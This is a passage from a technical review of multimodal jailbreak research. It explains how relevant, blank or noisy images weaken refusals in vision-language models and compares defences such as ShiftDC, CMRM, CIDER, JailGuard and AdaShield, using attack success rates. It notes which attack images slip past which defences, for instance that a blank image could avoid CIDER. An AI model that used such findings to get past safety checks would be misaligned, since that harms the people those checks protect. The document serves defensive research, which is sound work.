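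$$d = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

The vector $d$ points from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. Projecting a new state onto it gives a single number:

$$s(x) = \frac{h(x)\cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

A higher $s$ means the state is more like those of harmful requests. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two, with invented numbers. Suppose the average harmful state is (5, 4) and the average harmless state is (1, 1). Then $d$ = (4, 3), its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.8, 0.6). Suppose also that the model refuses when $s$ is above 4.

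| Input | Hidden state | $s$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request as text | (4, 3) | 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0 | Refuses |
| Same request with image A | (1, 4) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2 | Answers |
| Same request with image B | (1, 7) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.0 | Refuses |

Image B moves the state further than image A, but at a right angle to $d$, so the projection onto $d$ stays the same. A large distance on a plot between inputs with images and inputs without them therefore doesn't show that the images weakened the refusal signal.

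The name "refusal direction" also implies that the direction affects whether the model refuses. That needs testing, because the calculation only finds a difference between harmful and harmless requests, and refusal may not depend on that difference.

### The same content as an image and as a caption

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They collected harmful and harmless requests with related images, then made a text version of each by replacing the image with a caption. At each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones using the last token's hidden state.

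In the middle layers, probes trained on the text versions were about 90% accurate on text, but only about 60% accurate on the versions with images. Most of the errors were harmful inputs labelled as safe. The probes gave that label to about 70% of the harmful inputs and 95% of the harmless ones. Zou and colleagues call this "safety perception distortion", meaning that the image moves the state towards the safe side of a boundary learned from text.

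A uniform shift can't fully explain the effect, because the images also made harmful and harmless inputs harder to tell apart. If every image moved the state by the same amount in the same direction, the two kinds of input would stay just as far apart, and a probe trained on inputs with images would find the new boundary. The probes that Zou and colleagues trained on such inputs were only about 65% accurate.

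The captions may cause part of that blurring. A vision-language model wrote each caption with access to the request, so it could name the detail that makes the request dangerous. The model under test had to identify that detail from the image.

Zou and colleagues also compared the shift with attack success rates. They measured how closely the average change from caption to image aligned with their version of $d$, which points from harmful to safe. Attack success rates were higher when the alignment was closer. But this correlation is based on a few group averages, and two of the groups contain only successful or only failed requests, so their success rates are 100% and 0% by definition.

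This comparison also holds relevance roughly constant, because the caption describes the same subject as the image. It therefore measures the effect of presenting that subject as an image instead of text. Measuring the effect of relevance would require comparing images that match the query with images that don't.

An earlier finding by Xu and colleagues (2025), cited in Lee and colleagues' *Compositional Unalignment*, is consistent with this. In that work, mapping images into the language model's space put their hidden states outside the region where the model's safety mechanism activates. This account also concerns images in general.

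### Blank images and noise

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a related model, ShareGPT4V, on harmful requests in five forms: alone, with a caption, with a blank image, with an image degraded by random noise, and with the original image. One test set, VLSafe, has 1,110 harmful requests with harmless pictures. The other has 330 jailbreak prompts, which they paired with related photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset.

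The table shows the percentage of responses that a judge, Llama 3.1 8B, rated unsafe.

| Model and test | Request only | With caption | Blank image | Noisy image | Original image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLSafe | 1.9 | 5.5 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VLSafe | 0.7 | 1.3 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 31.8 |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 4.1 | 5.3 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreak prompts | 12.7 | 4.9 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 21.5 |
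| LLaVA-1.5-13B, jailbreak prompts | 3.0 | 1.8 | 16.3 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| ShareGPT4V, jailbreak prompts | 10.2 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 19.3 |

On average across the six rows, adding a blank image raised the unsafe rate by 30 points. Replacing the blank image with the original then lowered it by about one point. The original image produced a higher rate than the blank one in only two rows, both from VLSafe.

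This is good evidence that adding any image weakens refusals in these models. It's a weak test of relevance, because the pictures are harmless and an everyday photograph can only loosely match a request about malware. The judge's criterion may also inflate the rates of unsafe responses with images. Liu, Shang and colleagues treated "safe" as equivalent to a refusal, so a response that ignored the request and described the picture could count as unsafe.

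They also plotted the last token's hidden states at the top layer, reduced to two dimensions. Inputs with images formed clusters clearly separate from inputs without them, and inputs with blank or noisy images fell on the same side as those with the original images. As image B in the invented example shows, this separation alone doesn't establish that the refusal signal changed.

### What happens when researchers undo the shift

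Hidden states and harmful answers could be correlated because they share a cause. For example, if a model recognises some dangerous objects poorly, requests about those objects would have harmless-looking hidden states and also get more harmful answers, even if the part of the state that researchers measured had no influence on the answer. Researchers can test this by changing the state directly while keeping the image, the request and the model's weights the same. If refusals return, the change to the state must have caused them.

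Some directions that separate harmful from harmless inputs fail such a test. Lee and colleagues found directions that identified harmful combinations of image and text almost perfectly, but removing those directions either left refusals in place or made the output incoherent.

The correction that Zou and colleagues propose, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the image's shift that lies along the safety direction. With $\hat{d} = d / \lVert d \rVert$,

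$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h_{\text{image}} - \left[(h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{text}})\cdot \hat{d}\,\right]\hat{d}$$

In the invented example, image A shifts the state by (−3, 1), which lowers the projection by 1.8. ShiftDC would add that 1.8 back along $\hat{d}$, giving a state of (2.44, 5.08). This returns the projection to 5.0, and the model refuses. It also keeps the rest of the shift, which may carry information about the picture.

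Zou and colleagues tested ShiftDC on five models, using two safety benchmarks and two tests of visual reasoning. They report that ShiftDC made the models at least as safe as their underlying language models without reducing general performance.

The method from Liu, Shang and colleagues, called CMRM, estimates the shift from images that carry no information:

$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

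Here $h_{\text{blank}}$ is the state with a blank or corrupted image, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. They tried one version that uses a single direction for the whole dataset and another that calculates a separate correction for each request. (A later equation in their paper subtracts the vector instead of adding it, which would move the state the wrong way, so it's probably a sign error.)

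| Model | VLSafe, original image | Dataset-wide correction | Separate corrections | Request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5% | 5.4% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 4.1% |

The correction nearly eliminated unsafe responses in all three models, with little loss of performance on two tests of usefulness. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, fell from 68.0% to about 66%, and the 13-billion-parameter model's scores hardly changed.

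What the correction leaves in place is just as informative. At full strength ($\alpha = 1$), the formula can be rearranged as

$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h_{\text{text}} + (h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{blank}})$$

The bracket contains whatever the original image adds beyond a blank one, including any effect of its subject. The models still refuse when that part remains, so in these models, with these loosely related photographs, the content of the image was not enough by itself to produce many harmful answers.

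However, ShareGPT4V's corrected rates are lower than its rate with the request alone, so the correction did more than undo the effect of the image. It may have made the model more likely to refuse in general. The two usefulness tests, ScienceQA and LLaVA-Bench, could miss this because they consist of ordinary questions, which a model could still answer even if it had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. A stricter test would include such requests and compare the correction with a random change of the same size to the hidden state.

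### Authority and danger images in Gemma 3 12B

*MMJailBench* comes closer to measuring the effect of what an image shows, because its diagnostics compare two kinds of relevant image in Gemma 3 12B. The model's attack success rate was 71.6% with authorization documents and 64.7% with danger scenes.

The researchers matched cases that differed only in the kind of image, authority or danger, and recorded the hidden state just before the model began its answer. The two kinds of image produced increasingly different states in deeper layers, and the difference grew most sharply at layer 42. They then subtracted the average state for danger images from the average state for authority images to get a direction, and tested it on held-out pairs. The states for authority images again lay further along this direction than those for danger images, in every area of harm.

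The check on new pairs shows that the pattern wasn't an accident of the first sample, but it doesn't connect the pattern to refusal. An official document looks very different from a dangerous scene and contains writing, so a model that understands images should represent the two differently even if the difference doesn't affect its answer. *MMJailBench* doesn't report two tests that could show a connection. Projecting both sets of states onto a refusal direction would show whether authority images also make a request look less harmful, and reversing the shift would show whether it changes the answers.

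The researchers also measured attention from the last position of the prompt. At the layer where the states diverged, attention to both the words naming the harmful task and the image tokens was lower with authority images. The researchers suggest that authority cues redistribute attention as the model begins its response, which would help explain why it refuses less often.

This explanation has two limitations. The researchers chose a subset of cases in which authority documents play a prominent role, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere. Both conditions also use relevant images. The diagnostics can help explain a seven-point difference between documents and danger scenes, but they can't show the effect of relevance without blank and nature images for comparison.

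### Two probes of relevance with little result

Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation of their results inside Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4B, using the composite images from their reassignment test. Each composite has 12 panels, three of which contain writing related to the harmful request. If the surrounding pictures compete with the writing for attention, their content might change how much attention the writing gets.

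In Qwen3-VL-8B, the writing got between 39% and 47% of the attention to the image, compared with the 25% (3/12) it would get if attention were even across the panels. Replacing relevant scenes with reassigned ones changed the writing's share by only 0.17 percentage points, though it clearly reduced harmful answers.

In Gemma-3-4B, the share of attention to the writing stayed between 24.3% and 25.6% in every condition, while the attack success rate ranged from 41% with unrelated photographs to 73% with random noise. Differences in attention to the writing therefore can't explain the differences in harmful answers in either model.

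Chen and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict *MMJailBench*, which measured attention to harmful words at one layer of a different model and compared two kinds of relevant image. But their result makes it harder to treat attention as a general explanation. Attention weights are also an incomplete measure of influence, because a token's effect depends on its value vector as well as its weight.

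In their second probe, they asked each model whether the image was related to the request and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. This gives a log-odds score, which is higher when the model judges the image more related.

| Surrounding pictures | Qwen3-VL-8B, mean (standard deviation) | Gemma-3-4B, mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | −2.1 (7.3) | 2.5 (1.4) |
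| Unrelated photographs | −3.9 (7.1) | 1.3 (1.4) |
| Relevant scenes | −2.3 (6.8) | 2.1 (1.6) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the probe is too noisy to use, since Qwen's scores vary by about 7 from one image to another while the averages differ by less than 2. This variation matters less for the averages than for single images, because each average covers 313 requests and has a standard error of about 0.4. A more basic problem is that both models rated images of random noise at least as related to the request as relevant scenes. The probe's question may explain this, because every composite contains writing related to the request, so "yes" is a reasonable answer whatever the surrounding pictures show.

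### Why blank and nature images might do so little

In *MMJailBench*, blank images raised the attack success rate by only 2.2 points, and nature images raised it by even less. An explanation of the effect of relevant images should also account for these small increases.

**A general shift caused by any image** is the explanation best supported by measurements inside models, because refusals return when CMRM removes a shift measured with meaningless images. It predicts that blank images should greatly weaken refusals. They do in LLaVA-1.5, but the *MMJailBench* results fit this prediction badly. Even if requests written in images hid half of the effect in its "no image" tests, the rise with blank images would be only 4.4 points. Newer models may have a smaller shift, or they may register harmful requests so strongly that the shift rarely prevents refusal.

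**A shift caused by matching content** easily explains the small numbers, since a blank canvas or a forest doesn't match a harmful request. The reassignment test on Qwen3-VL-8B is behavioural evidence for it. There is almost no evidence from inside models, because Chen and colleagues' probe of relatedness didn't work and the two correction studies didn't compare matching images with mismatched ones. The explanation is also incomplete, because it covers which images should matter but not whether a match makes the request look less harmful or makes a helpful answer easier to write.

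If **perceived legitimacy** is the cause, blank and nature images should have little effect because they don't suggest that anyone has approved the request. The explanation also fits the higher rate for authorization documents in Gemma 3 12B. But danger scenes don't suggest approval either, and the rate was still much higher with them than with nature images. Legitimacy may therefore add to the effect of some images, but it can't explain most of the effect of relevance.

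**Reduced attention to harmful words** is hard to reconcile with the blank-image controls. Attention weights add up to 1, so a blank image's tokens compete with the words of the request just as a photograph's do. The explanation works only if relevant images draw attention away from the harmful words and blank ones don't. *MMJailBench* didn't measure attention with blank images, and Chen and colleagues found almost no change in attention to the harmful text when the image was no longer relevant.

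The first two explanations can both be true of the same model. In the invented example, the text request has a projection of 5.0 and the model refuses above 4. Suppose any image lowers the projection by 0.7, and one whose subject matches the request lowers it by another 0.6. The model then still refuses with a blank image, which gives a projection of 4.3, but answers with a matching image, which gives 3.7.

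In behavioural tests on such a model, relevance would appear to cause all of the failures to refuse, because blank images alone would cause none. A correction like CMRM would seem to show the opposite, because removing the general shift of 0.7 would raise the projection to 4.4 and restore the refusal. But removing the 0.6 due to relevance would also restore it. So CMRM's success in LLaVA-1.5 doesn't rule out a role for relevance in newer models. Measuring the two shifts separately, with blank, reassigned and matching images for the same requests, would show how much each contributes.

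## Trials of filters that inspect only the image

An image-only filter inspects or alters the image without processing the request. It can be placed in front of any vision-language model, whereas correcting a model's hidden states requires access to the model's internals. Such filters can remove or detect many pixel perturbations, and some can recognize words in an image. But they can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one sent with the same image.

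### What the filters look for

- **Perturbation:** Some filters try to destroy or expose pixel perturbations. They add random noise, smooth the image, compress it, or rebuild it with an image-generating network, which researchers call purification.
- **Unusual statistics:** Others measure numerical properties of the image, such as how varied its pixels are, and flag unusual values.
- **Forbidden content:** A classifier looks for things that a provider doesn't allow, such as nudity or graphic violence.
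- **Written words:** Text-recognition software extracts any writing, and a word list or a text classifier checks it.

An ordinary photograph of a scene relevant to the query has no perturbation, usually contains no text, and has normal image statistics. All four kinds of filter should let it through unless its subject is forbidden.

### How purification treats a photograph

Diffusion-based purification uses a network that developers trained by adding random noise to pictures and teaching the network to remove it. To purify an image $x$, the usual method first adds noise on purpose:

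$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. The network then removes the noise in small steps.

Suppose a perturbation changes each pixel's brightness by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the added noise typically changes it by 40, which is enough to hide the perturbation at any one pixel. A dark bicycle frame might differ from the pale wall behind it by 100 across thousands of pixels. Averaged over 1,000 pixels, the noise shrinks to about 40/√1,000, or 1.3, so the frame is still easy to see. The network fills in the detail that photographs usually have, which restores the frame and mostly leaves out the perturbation.

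A good purifier preserves the subject of an image, so a picture of a bicycle still shows the same bicycle afterward. If that subject makes a harmful answer more likely, purification does not remove the cause. Much stronger noise would erase the subject, but the model could then no longer answer users' questions about their pictures.

Removing content from an image can also increase harmful answers, as it did for Gemma-3-4B when Chen and colleagues blurred the unrelated photographs in a composite. Replacing those photographs with flat colour had a similar effect, with an attack success rate of 58%. Both tests left the harmful writing in place, so neither shows what blurring a single relevant photograph would do.

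Purification doesn't fully solve the problem of perturbations either. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that perturbed images still led to many harmful answers after denoising. They used denoising as a detector instead. Their defence, CIDER, relies on the fact that images optimised to produce harmful answers tend to resemble harmful requests when an encoder turns both into vectors, and lose some of that resemblance when denoised. CIDER refuses a request if

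$$\cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{image}}) - \cos(E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{denoised}}) > \tau$$

The vectors $E$ come from LLaVA-1.5's encoders, and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. CIDER applies up to 350 denoising steps and checks the difference every 50 steps. To use invented numbers, a threshold of 0.05 would flag a perturbed image whose similarity to the request falls from 0.30 to 0.22, but pass an ordinary photograph whose similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.29.

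CIDER needs the text of the request, so it isn't strictly an image-only filter. But it uses the text only to find perturbations in the image, not to check whether the request is harmful.

CIDER detected 79.7% of 800 pairs of harmful requests and perturbed images. Xu and colleagues had set the threshold so that 95% of unperturbed images would pass when paired with harmful requests, which means CIDER is meant to let through a harmful request with an ordinary photograph. Their preliminary experiments paired 40 harmful requests with five unperturbed photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection, so most of those pairs probably didn't match in subject.

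### One verdict for every request

Whether an answer is harmful depends on both the request $q$ and the image $I$. An image-only filter computes its verdict $f(I)$ without $q$, so it gives the same verdict for every request paired with that image.

Suppose people send a model the same photograph of a front-door lock 1,000 times. In 990 cases they want to oil the lock, replace it or find a key that fits, and in the other 10 they want to break into someone's home.

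| Filter's decision | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every time | 0 | 0 |
| Block every time | 10 | 990 |
| Block half the time, at random | 5 | 495 |

For each harmful request it stops, the filter also blocks 99 harmless ones, whichever policy it uses. A better image classifier wouldn't change this ratio, because any detail it could identify, such as the lock's make and age, is the same in all 1,000 cases. In practice the same photograph rarely arrives so often, but the argument also applies to different photographs of locks if nothing in them indicates what the users want.

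Suppose one harmful answer is as bad as $c$ refusals of harmless requests. Passing the photograph leads to at most ten harmful answers, which are as bad as $10c$ refusals, while blocking it leads to 990 refusals. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if $c$ is greater than 99. If the model would refuse seven of the ten harmful requests by itself, passing the photograph leads to only three harmful answers, and $c$ would have to exceed 330. A developer might set $c$ that high for the gravest harms, but is unlikely to do so for every harm that an ordinary photograph could help with.

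Blocking an image is easier to justify when nearly all the requests that come with it are harmful. An image with a perturbation computed to defeat refusals has few innocent uses, so blocking it stops few legitimate requests. The same is true of images that are illegal to possess.

A filter that inspects only the image is insufficient in the sense that, when the same image accompanies both harmful and harmless requests, it must let some harmful requests through or refuse some harmless ones, however well it analyzes the image. The filter can still be useful, and the model may still refuse a harmful request that gets past it.

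Filters that alter images face the same limit, because they return the same altered image whatever the request. An altered image that still shows enough of the lock to help the person replacing it also shows enough to help the burglar.

### Perturbation defences on both kinds of image

Few trials have run the same defence on both perturbed and query-relevant images. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) did so with JailGuard, using 200 harmful requests and six open models. They also tested CIDER, but only on perturbed images, the kind it was designed for.

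JailGuard makes altered copies of an input and compares the model's responses to them. In this trial, it rotated the image by random angles. An attack that barely works may fail on some copies, so the model refuses some and answers others. JailGuard treats a large disagreement between responses as a sign of a possible attack. The model responds to the request with each copy of the image, so the result depends on the request as well as the image.

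The table gives average attack success rates for the six models. A classifier built for the set of harmful requests judged whether each attack succeeded. The relevant images combine a scene with a written phrase, as in MM-SafetyBench.

| Image | No defence | With CIDER | With JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed photograph, smaller limit on changes | 36.5% | 4.3% | 24.1% |
| Perturbed photograph, larger limit on changes | 36.6% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
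| Pattern optimised from random noise | 39.8% | 2.8% | 25.9% |
| Pattern optimised on several models | 42.1% | 2.7% | 20.8% |
| Perturbation found by querying the target model | 38.1% | not tested | 19.6% |
| Relevant scene with written phrase | 22.2% | not tested | 11.7% |
| Blank image | 39.9% | not tested | not tested |
| No image | 22.6% | not tested | not tested |

CIDER reduced harmful answers by 25 to 39 percentage points across the four kinds of perturbed image. The rates with CIDER are multiples of 1/160, so they seem to cover 160 requests instead of 200, probably because Xu and colleagues had used the other 40 to develop the defence. Leaving out those 40 could shift the averages slightly, but it can't account for falls this large.

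However, the perturbed images produced about as many harmful answers as a blank one (an average of 38.6%, compared with 39.9%, without a defence). Perhaps the perturbations transferred poorly, since the researchers had computed many of them on models other than the target. Removing them perfectly would have left the models about as unsafe. CIDER lowered the rates because it refuses the whole request when it detects a perturbation, including requests that the model would have answered whatever the image. A person could probably avoid CIDER by sending a blank image, which has no perturbation to detect.

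JailGuard cut the rate for relevant images, which it was expected to miss, by 47%, compared with an average of 39% for the five kinds of perturbation, which it was expected to catch. It detected 51% of relevant images and 59% of perturbed ones. Rotating an image may make the written phrase harder to read, and comparing answers can reveal inconsistent refusals whatever caused them.

Both defences also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On MM-Vet, a test of everyday visual tasks scored from 0 to 1, the six models averaged 0.298 without a defence, 0.194 with CIDER and 0.184 with JailGuard. The score of the 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 fell from 0.227 to 0.044 with JailGuard. Part of JailGuard's success with relevant images may come from over-refusal, since a defence that refuses so many ordinary requests will also stop some harmful ones.

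CIDER's loss is surprising for a detector meant to pass 95% of unperturbed images. Possibly, because MM-Vet's questions are about the images they come with, denoising removes details that a question refers to, and the similarity between image and text then falls much as it does for a perturbed image. If so, CIDER might also flag some relevant photographs that come with harmful requests, but it would do so because the image matches the text, which is also true of harmless questions.

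*OmniSafeBench-MM* compared several defences on GPT-4o against four kinds of attack image. The defences included CIDER, JailGuard, UniGuard (which the paper classes as purification) and LlavaGuard, a classifier for unsafe images. The attack images did not include pixel perturbations or query-relevant images of the kind used in MM-SafetyBench.

| Image | No defence | UniGuard | JailGuard | CIDER | LlavaGuard |
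|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite of many panels | 23.0% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 21.4% |
| Instruction written in the image | 9.7% | 6.3% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Disguised writing | 56.6% | 49.5% | 56.1% | 55.5% | 56.3% |
| Harmful meaning divided between image and text | 12.9% | 3.9% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 12.1% |

The three perturbation defences nearly eliminated harmful answers with the composites, even though these images contain no perturbation. The composites include small panels of text related to the request. Denoising could blur that text and cause the drop in similarity that CIDER detects, while rotating or otherwise altering the image might make the text unreadable. But CIDER and JailGuard did little against the other three kinds of image, and even UniGuard left most of the harmful answers in place when the image contained plain or disguised text.

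LlavaGuard lowered the rates by only 0.3 to 1.6 points. *OmniSafeBench-MM* groups it with guards that judge whole requests, so this may not be a test of inspecting the image alone. But seeing the rest of the request should have made its task easier.

The comparison doesn't measure over-refusal, so some of the fall with composites may come from defences that would refuse any image with that layout.

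### Screening by entropy and file size

A filter based on image statistics would be cheap because it wouldn't need to recognise anything. Chen and colleagues tested two statistics on the panels of their composite attack images. The first was pixel entropy. For an image with 256 levels of brightness, the usual definition is

$$H = -\sum_{k=0}^{255} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of pixels at level $k$. (Levels that no pixel has add nothing.) A flat grey square has an entropy of 0 bits, and an image that uses all 256 levels equally has 8. Entropy ignores where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves it unchanged.

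The second statistic, the image's JPEG file size, does depend on arrangement. JPEG compresses smooth areas well, so a shuffled photograph makes a much larger file than the original.

The 3,756 attack panels, 12 for each of the 313 requests, came from the composites with relevant scenes in the reassignment test. The harmless class had 2,817 panels of the same size from the web, including photographs, fliers, party invitations and a meme.

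| Statistic | AUC | Harmless panels flagged when the screen catches 80% of attack panels |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG size | 0.63 | 67% |
| Entropy | 0.42 | not reported |
| Both together | 0.68 | 76% |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack panel scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entropy had an AUC below 0.5 because attack panels tended to have lower entropy than harmless ones. This was partly because a quarter of the attack panels were writing on a plain background. Treating low entropy as the sign of an attack would raise the AUC only to 0.58. Using both statistics improved the AUC but flagged more harmless panels at the 80% setting, which can happen because AUC averages performance over all settings.

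If 10 of every 10,000 panels belonged to attacks, the JPEG screen at the 80% setting would catch eight of them and flag about 6,700 harmless panels.

Chen and colleagues defined the two classes in a way that made them hard to separate. They counted a generated scene as an attack panel because of the composite it belonged to, even if nothing in the scene was harmful. In another version of the same attack, the harmless web images fill nine of the 12 panels. A screen that examines each panel separately could not flag those images in one setting and pass them in the other.

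The test also doesn't show whether a filter could detect a composite as a whole. People rarely upload grids of 12 small pictures, so a filter that recognised the layout might do much better than one that measured each panel. Recognising the layout wouldn't help with a single relevant photograph.

### Reading the words in an image

In MM-SafetyBench, images containing written phrases had the largest effect on harmful answers. A filter that reads text in images would have prevented most of the rise in LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful answers if it had caught every phrase.

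Xu and colleagues judge that text recognition can be effective against harmful writing in images, though it fails against perturbations. How well it works depends partly on whether the software can find the writing. Chen and colleagues cropped the panels of writing from 20 composites and ran an ordinary text-recognition program on them. Its character error rate was 11.5%, low enough for a filter to recognise most words. But when they ran it on the complete composites, only 8.3% yielded any of the expected words.

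Disguised writing is a further problem, because a filter that extracts the characters may still not recover their meaning.

Results from deployed models offer suggestive but indirect evidence about filters. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, instructions written in images succeeded 12.5% of the time on average with five commercial models and 39.0% with five open ones. The paper attributes the difference to the lack of strong text filtering or a guard model in many open systems. Commercial developers may also have trained their models to refuse such images, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of filters or guard models.

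Even perfect text recognition gives the filter only the words in the image. One person may photograph the warning label on a bottle of pesticide to ask whether the pesticide is safe to use near a pond, while another may send the same label with a harmful request. A filter that blocks the label because of its words blocks both requests. If the filter passes the words on to be checked alongside the request, it is no longer image-only.

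### Pictures that contain nothing forbidden

A filter for forbidden content works when the image itself shows something a provider would ban, but a query-relevant image often doesn't. For example, such a filter would be unlikely to flag the work scenes and official documents in MMJailBench, but these images had a larger effect than scenes of danger in its four-model comparison.

In *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined the extreme case, in which the image and the text are each harmless on their own. In one example from their benchmark, SIUO, a person who has finished their exams wants to sing to share their joy with everyone, and the photograph shows that they are in a library. In another, someone asks which tool would cut off part of an object to take home, and the object is a sculpture from the Terracotta Army.

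SIUO has 269 cases, 167 of them written by people, in nine areas that include self-harm, privacy and dangerous behaviour. The images had to come from social media or users' own photographs, and they couldn't be manipulated or contain explicit harmful content. The text couldn't openly encourage anything illegal or dangerous.

For the other 102 cases, GPT-4o was given 2,000 ordinary images and asked to write a question for each that would be unsafe only when combined with the image. It wrote 1,019 questions and refused the rest. An automated check of the text alone removed 55 unsafe questions, and human reviewers kept 102 of the remaining 964. The low yield suggests that good examples are hard to write automatically, though the reviewers also selected for difficulty. The yield doesn't show how often such requests occur in real use.

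Wang and colleagues then ran SIUO through two commercial input filters. Microsoft's filter for GPT-4 Vision rated 94.8% of the entries safe, and Google's filter for Gemini rated 96.0% as having negligible harm. These filters examine text as well as images, so their image checks alone presumably flagged no more than about 5%. The pass rates are high partly because the benchmark's creators chose inputs that look harmless. The filters also covered only a few categories, such as violence and self-harm, while SIUO includes others, such as privacy and respect for religious customs.

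Human evaluators judged 15 models' answers to the 167 human-written cases. GPT-4 Vision answered safely in 53.3% of them, Gemini 1.5 in 52.1% and GPT-4o in 50.9%. The other 12 models were below 50% (the paper's text gives 13, but its chart shows 12), with LLaVA-1.5-7B at 21.6%. If the Microsoft filter also flagged about 5% of these cases, it could have prevented at most one in nine of GPT-4 Vision's unsafe answers, even if the model had answered every flagged case unsafely.

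Adding a separate text filter wouldn't solve this. Each filter would classify its input as harmless both for the singer in the library and for a singer in their own kitchen, so a rule that combines only those two verdicts can't treat the cases differently.

Other benchmarks point to the same difficulty. *MSTS* (2025) has 400 unsafe combinations of image and text in 40 hazard categories. Two models were also tested on text-only versions, and both misunderstood the versions with images more often and gave more unsafe answers to them. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a safety training dataset, cites two more benchmarks in this area, VLSU and Multimodal Situational Safety.

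In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee and colleagues used training examples in which each image came with both a harmless request and a harmful one. These examples made Qwen2.5-VL-7B safer on SIUO and also raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers from 13.2% to 73.7%.

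## Trials of defences that judge image and request together

A joint defence judges the image and the request together, so it can treat singing in a library differently from singing at home. Developers can add a safety instruction, turn the image into text, steer the answer as the model writes it, or have a separate model check both inputs. Each approach has reduced harmful answers in some trials. But a defence that works on one model may have little effect on another, and some defences make models refuse a large share of harmless requests.

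### Adding a safety instruction

The simplest joint defence is to put a short instruction before the request, telling the model to refuse if the request is harmful. The model can consider this instruction together with the request and the image. Liu and colleagues tested such an instruction on 168 questions chosen at random from the 1,680 in MM-SafetyBench. It cut the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 77.33% to 15.68%.

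Liu and colleagues compared their instruction with MLLM-Protector, a 2024 defence in which one model checks the finished answer for harm and another rewrites it if necessary. On the full benchmark, MLLM-Protector cut LLaVA-7B's rate from 72.14% to 26.11%. They conclude that their instruction is, to some extent, as effective as defences that require training.

These results don't show which defence is better, because the questions differ and the two rates were already five points apart without a defence. The small version's rates are also imprecise because it has only 5 to 17 questions per scenario.

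The averages also include the five political and professional scenarios, where a model can fail just by answering without a disclaimer. If MLLM-Protector had stopped every harmful answer in the other eight scenarios but left a 68% failure rate in these five, its average would still be about 26%. An instruction to refuse might do better on such questions by making the model decline to give ordinary financial advice. To rank the two defences, someone would have to run both on the same questions with the same model and judge, and also count refusals of harmless requests.

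Liu and colleagues found that the instruction lowered the attack success rate of every model they tested, with the largest effect on LLaVA-1.5. They attribute the smaller effect on the other models to a weaker ability to follow instructions. Some of those models also started with low rates, which left less room for improvement.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdaShield*, developed the idea further. AdaShield adds a defence prompt $P$ to the front of the request $Q$:

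$$\hat{Q} = P \oplus Q$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means joining the two texts. In the fixed version, AdaShield-S, people write the prompt. It tells the model to check both the image and the request, refuse if they are unsafe, and otherwise answer normally. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) and *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describe how the adaptive version, AdaShield-A, works:

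1. A second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, using a small set of harmful examples.
2. This produces a pool of prompts suited to different kinds of attack.
3. When a new image and request arrive, AdaShield-A adds the prompt from the pool that best suits them.
4. If the input isn't similar enough to the known attacks, AdaShield-A can leave the prompt out, which should reduce over-refusal.

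Weng and colleagues tested the fixed and adaptive prompts on six open models, using images that combined a scene with a written phrase. The fixed prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 22.2% to 3.5%, and the adaptive one reduced it to 2.0%. Both did much better than JailGuard in the same trial.

The fixed prompt removed 94% of LLaVA-1.5's harmful answers but only about half of those from the smaller MiniGPT-4, reducing MiniGPT-4's rate from 12.5% to 6.5%. InstructBLIP started lower, at 10.5%, and fell to 1.0%, so a low starting rate doesn't explain MiniGPT-4's smaller improvement. Poor instruction-following is a plausible explanation.

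AdaShield had a much weaker effect on LLaVA-1.6 in another trial. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report in *IMMUNE* that it cut the model's attack success rate from 47.9% to 24.4%, while in Weng and colleagues' trial the fixed prompt cut it from 34.5% to 0.5%. The two trials used different questions and judges, and Ghosal and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of three answers was harmful.

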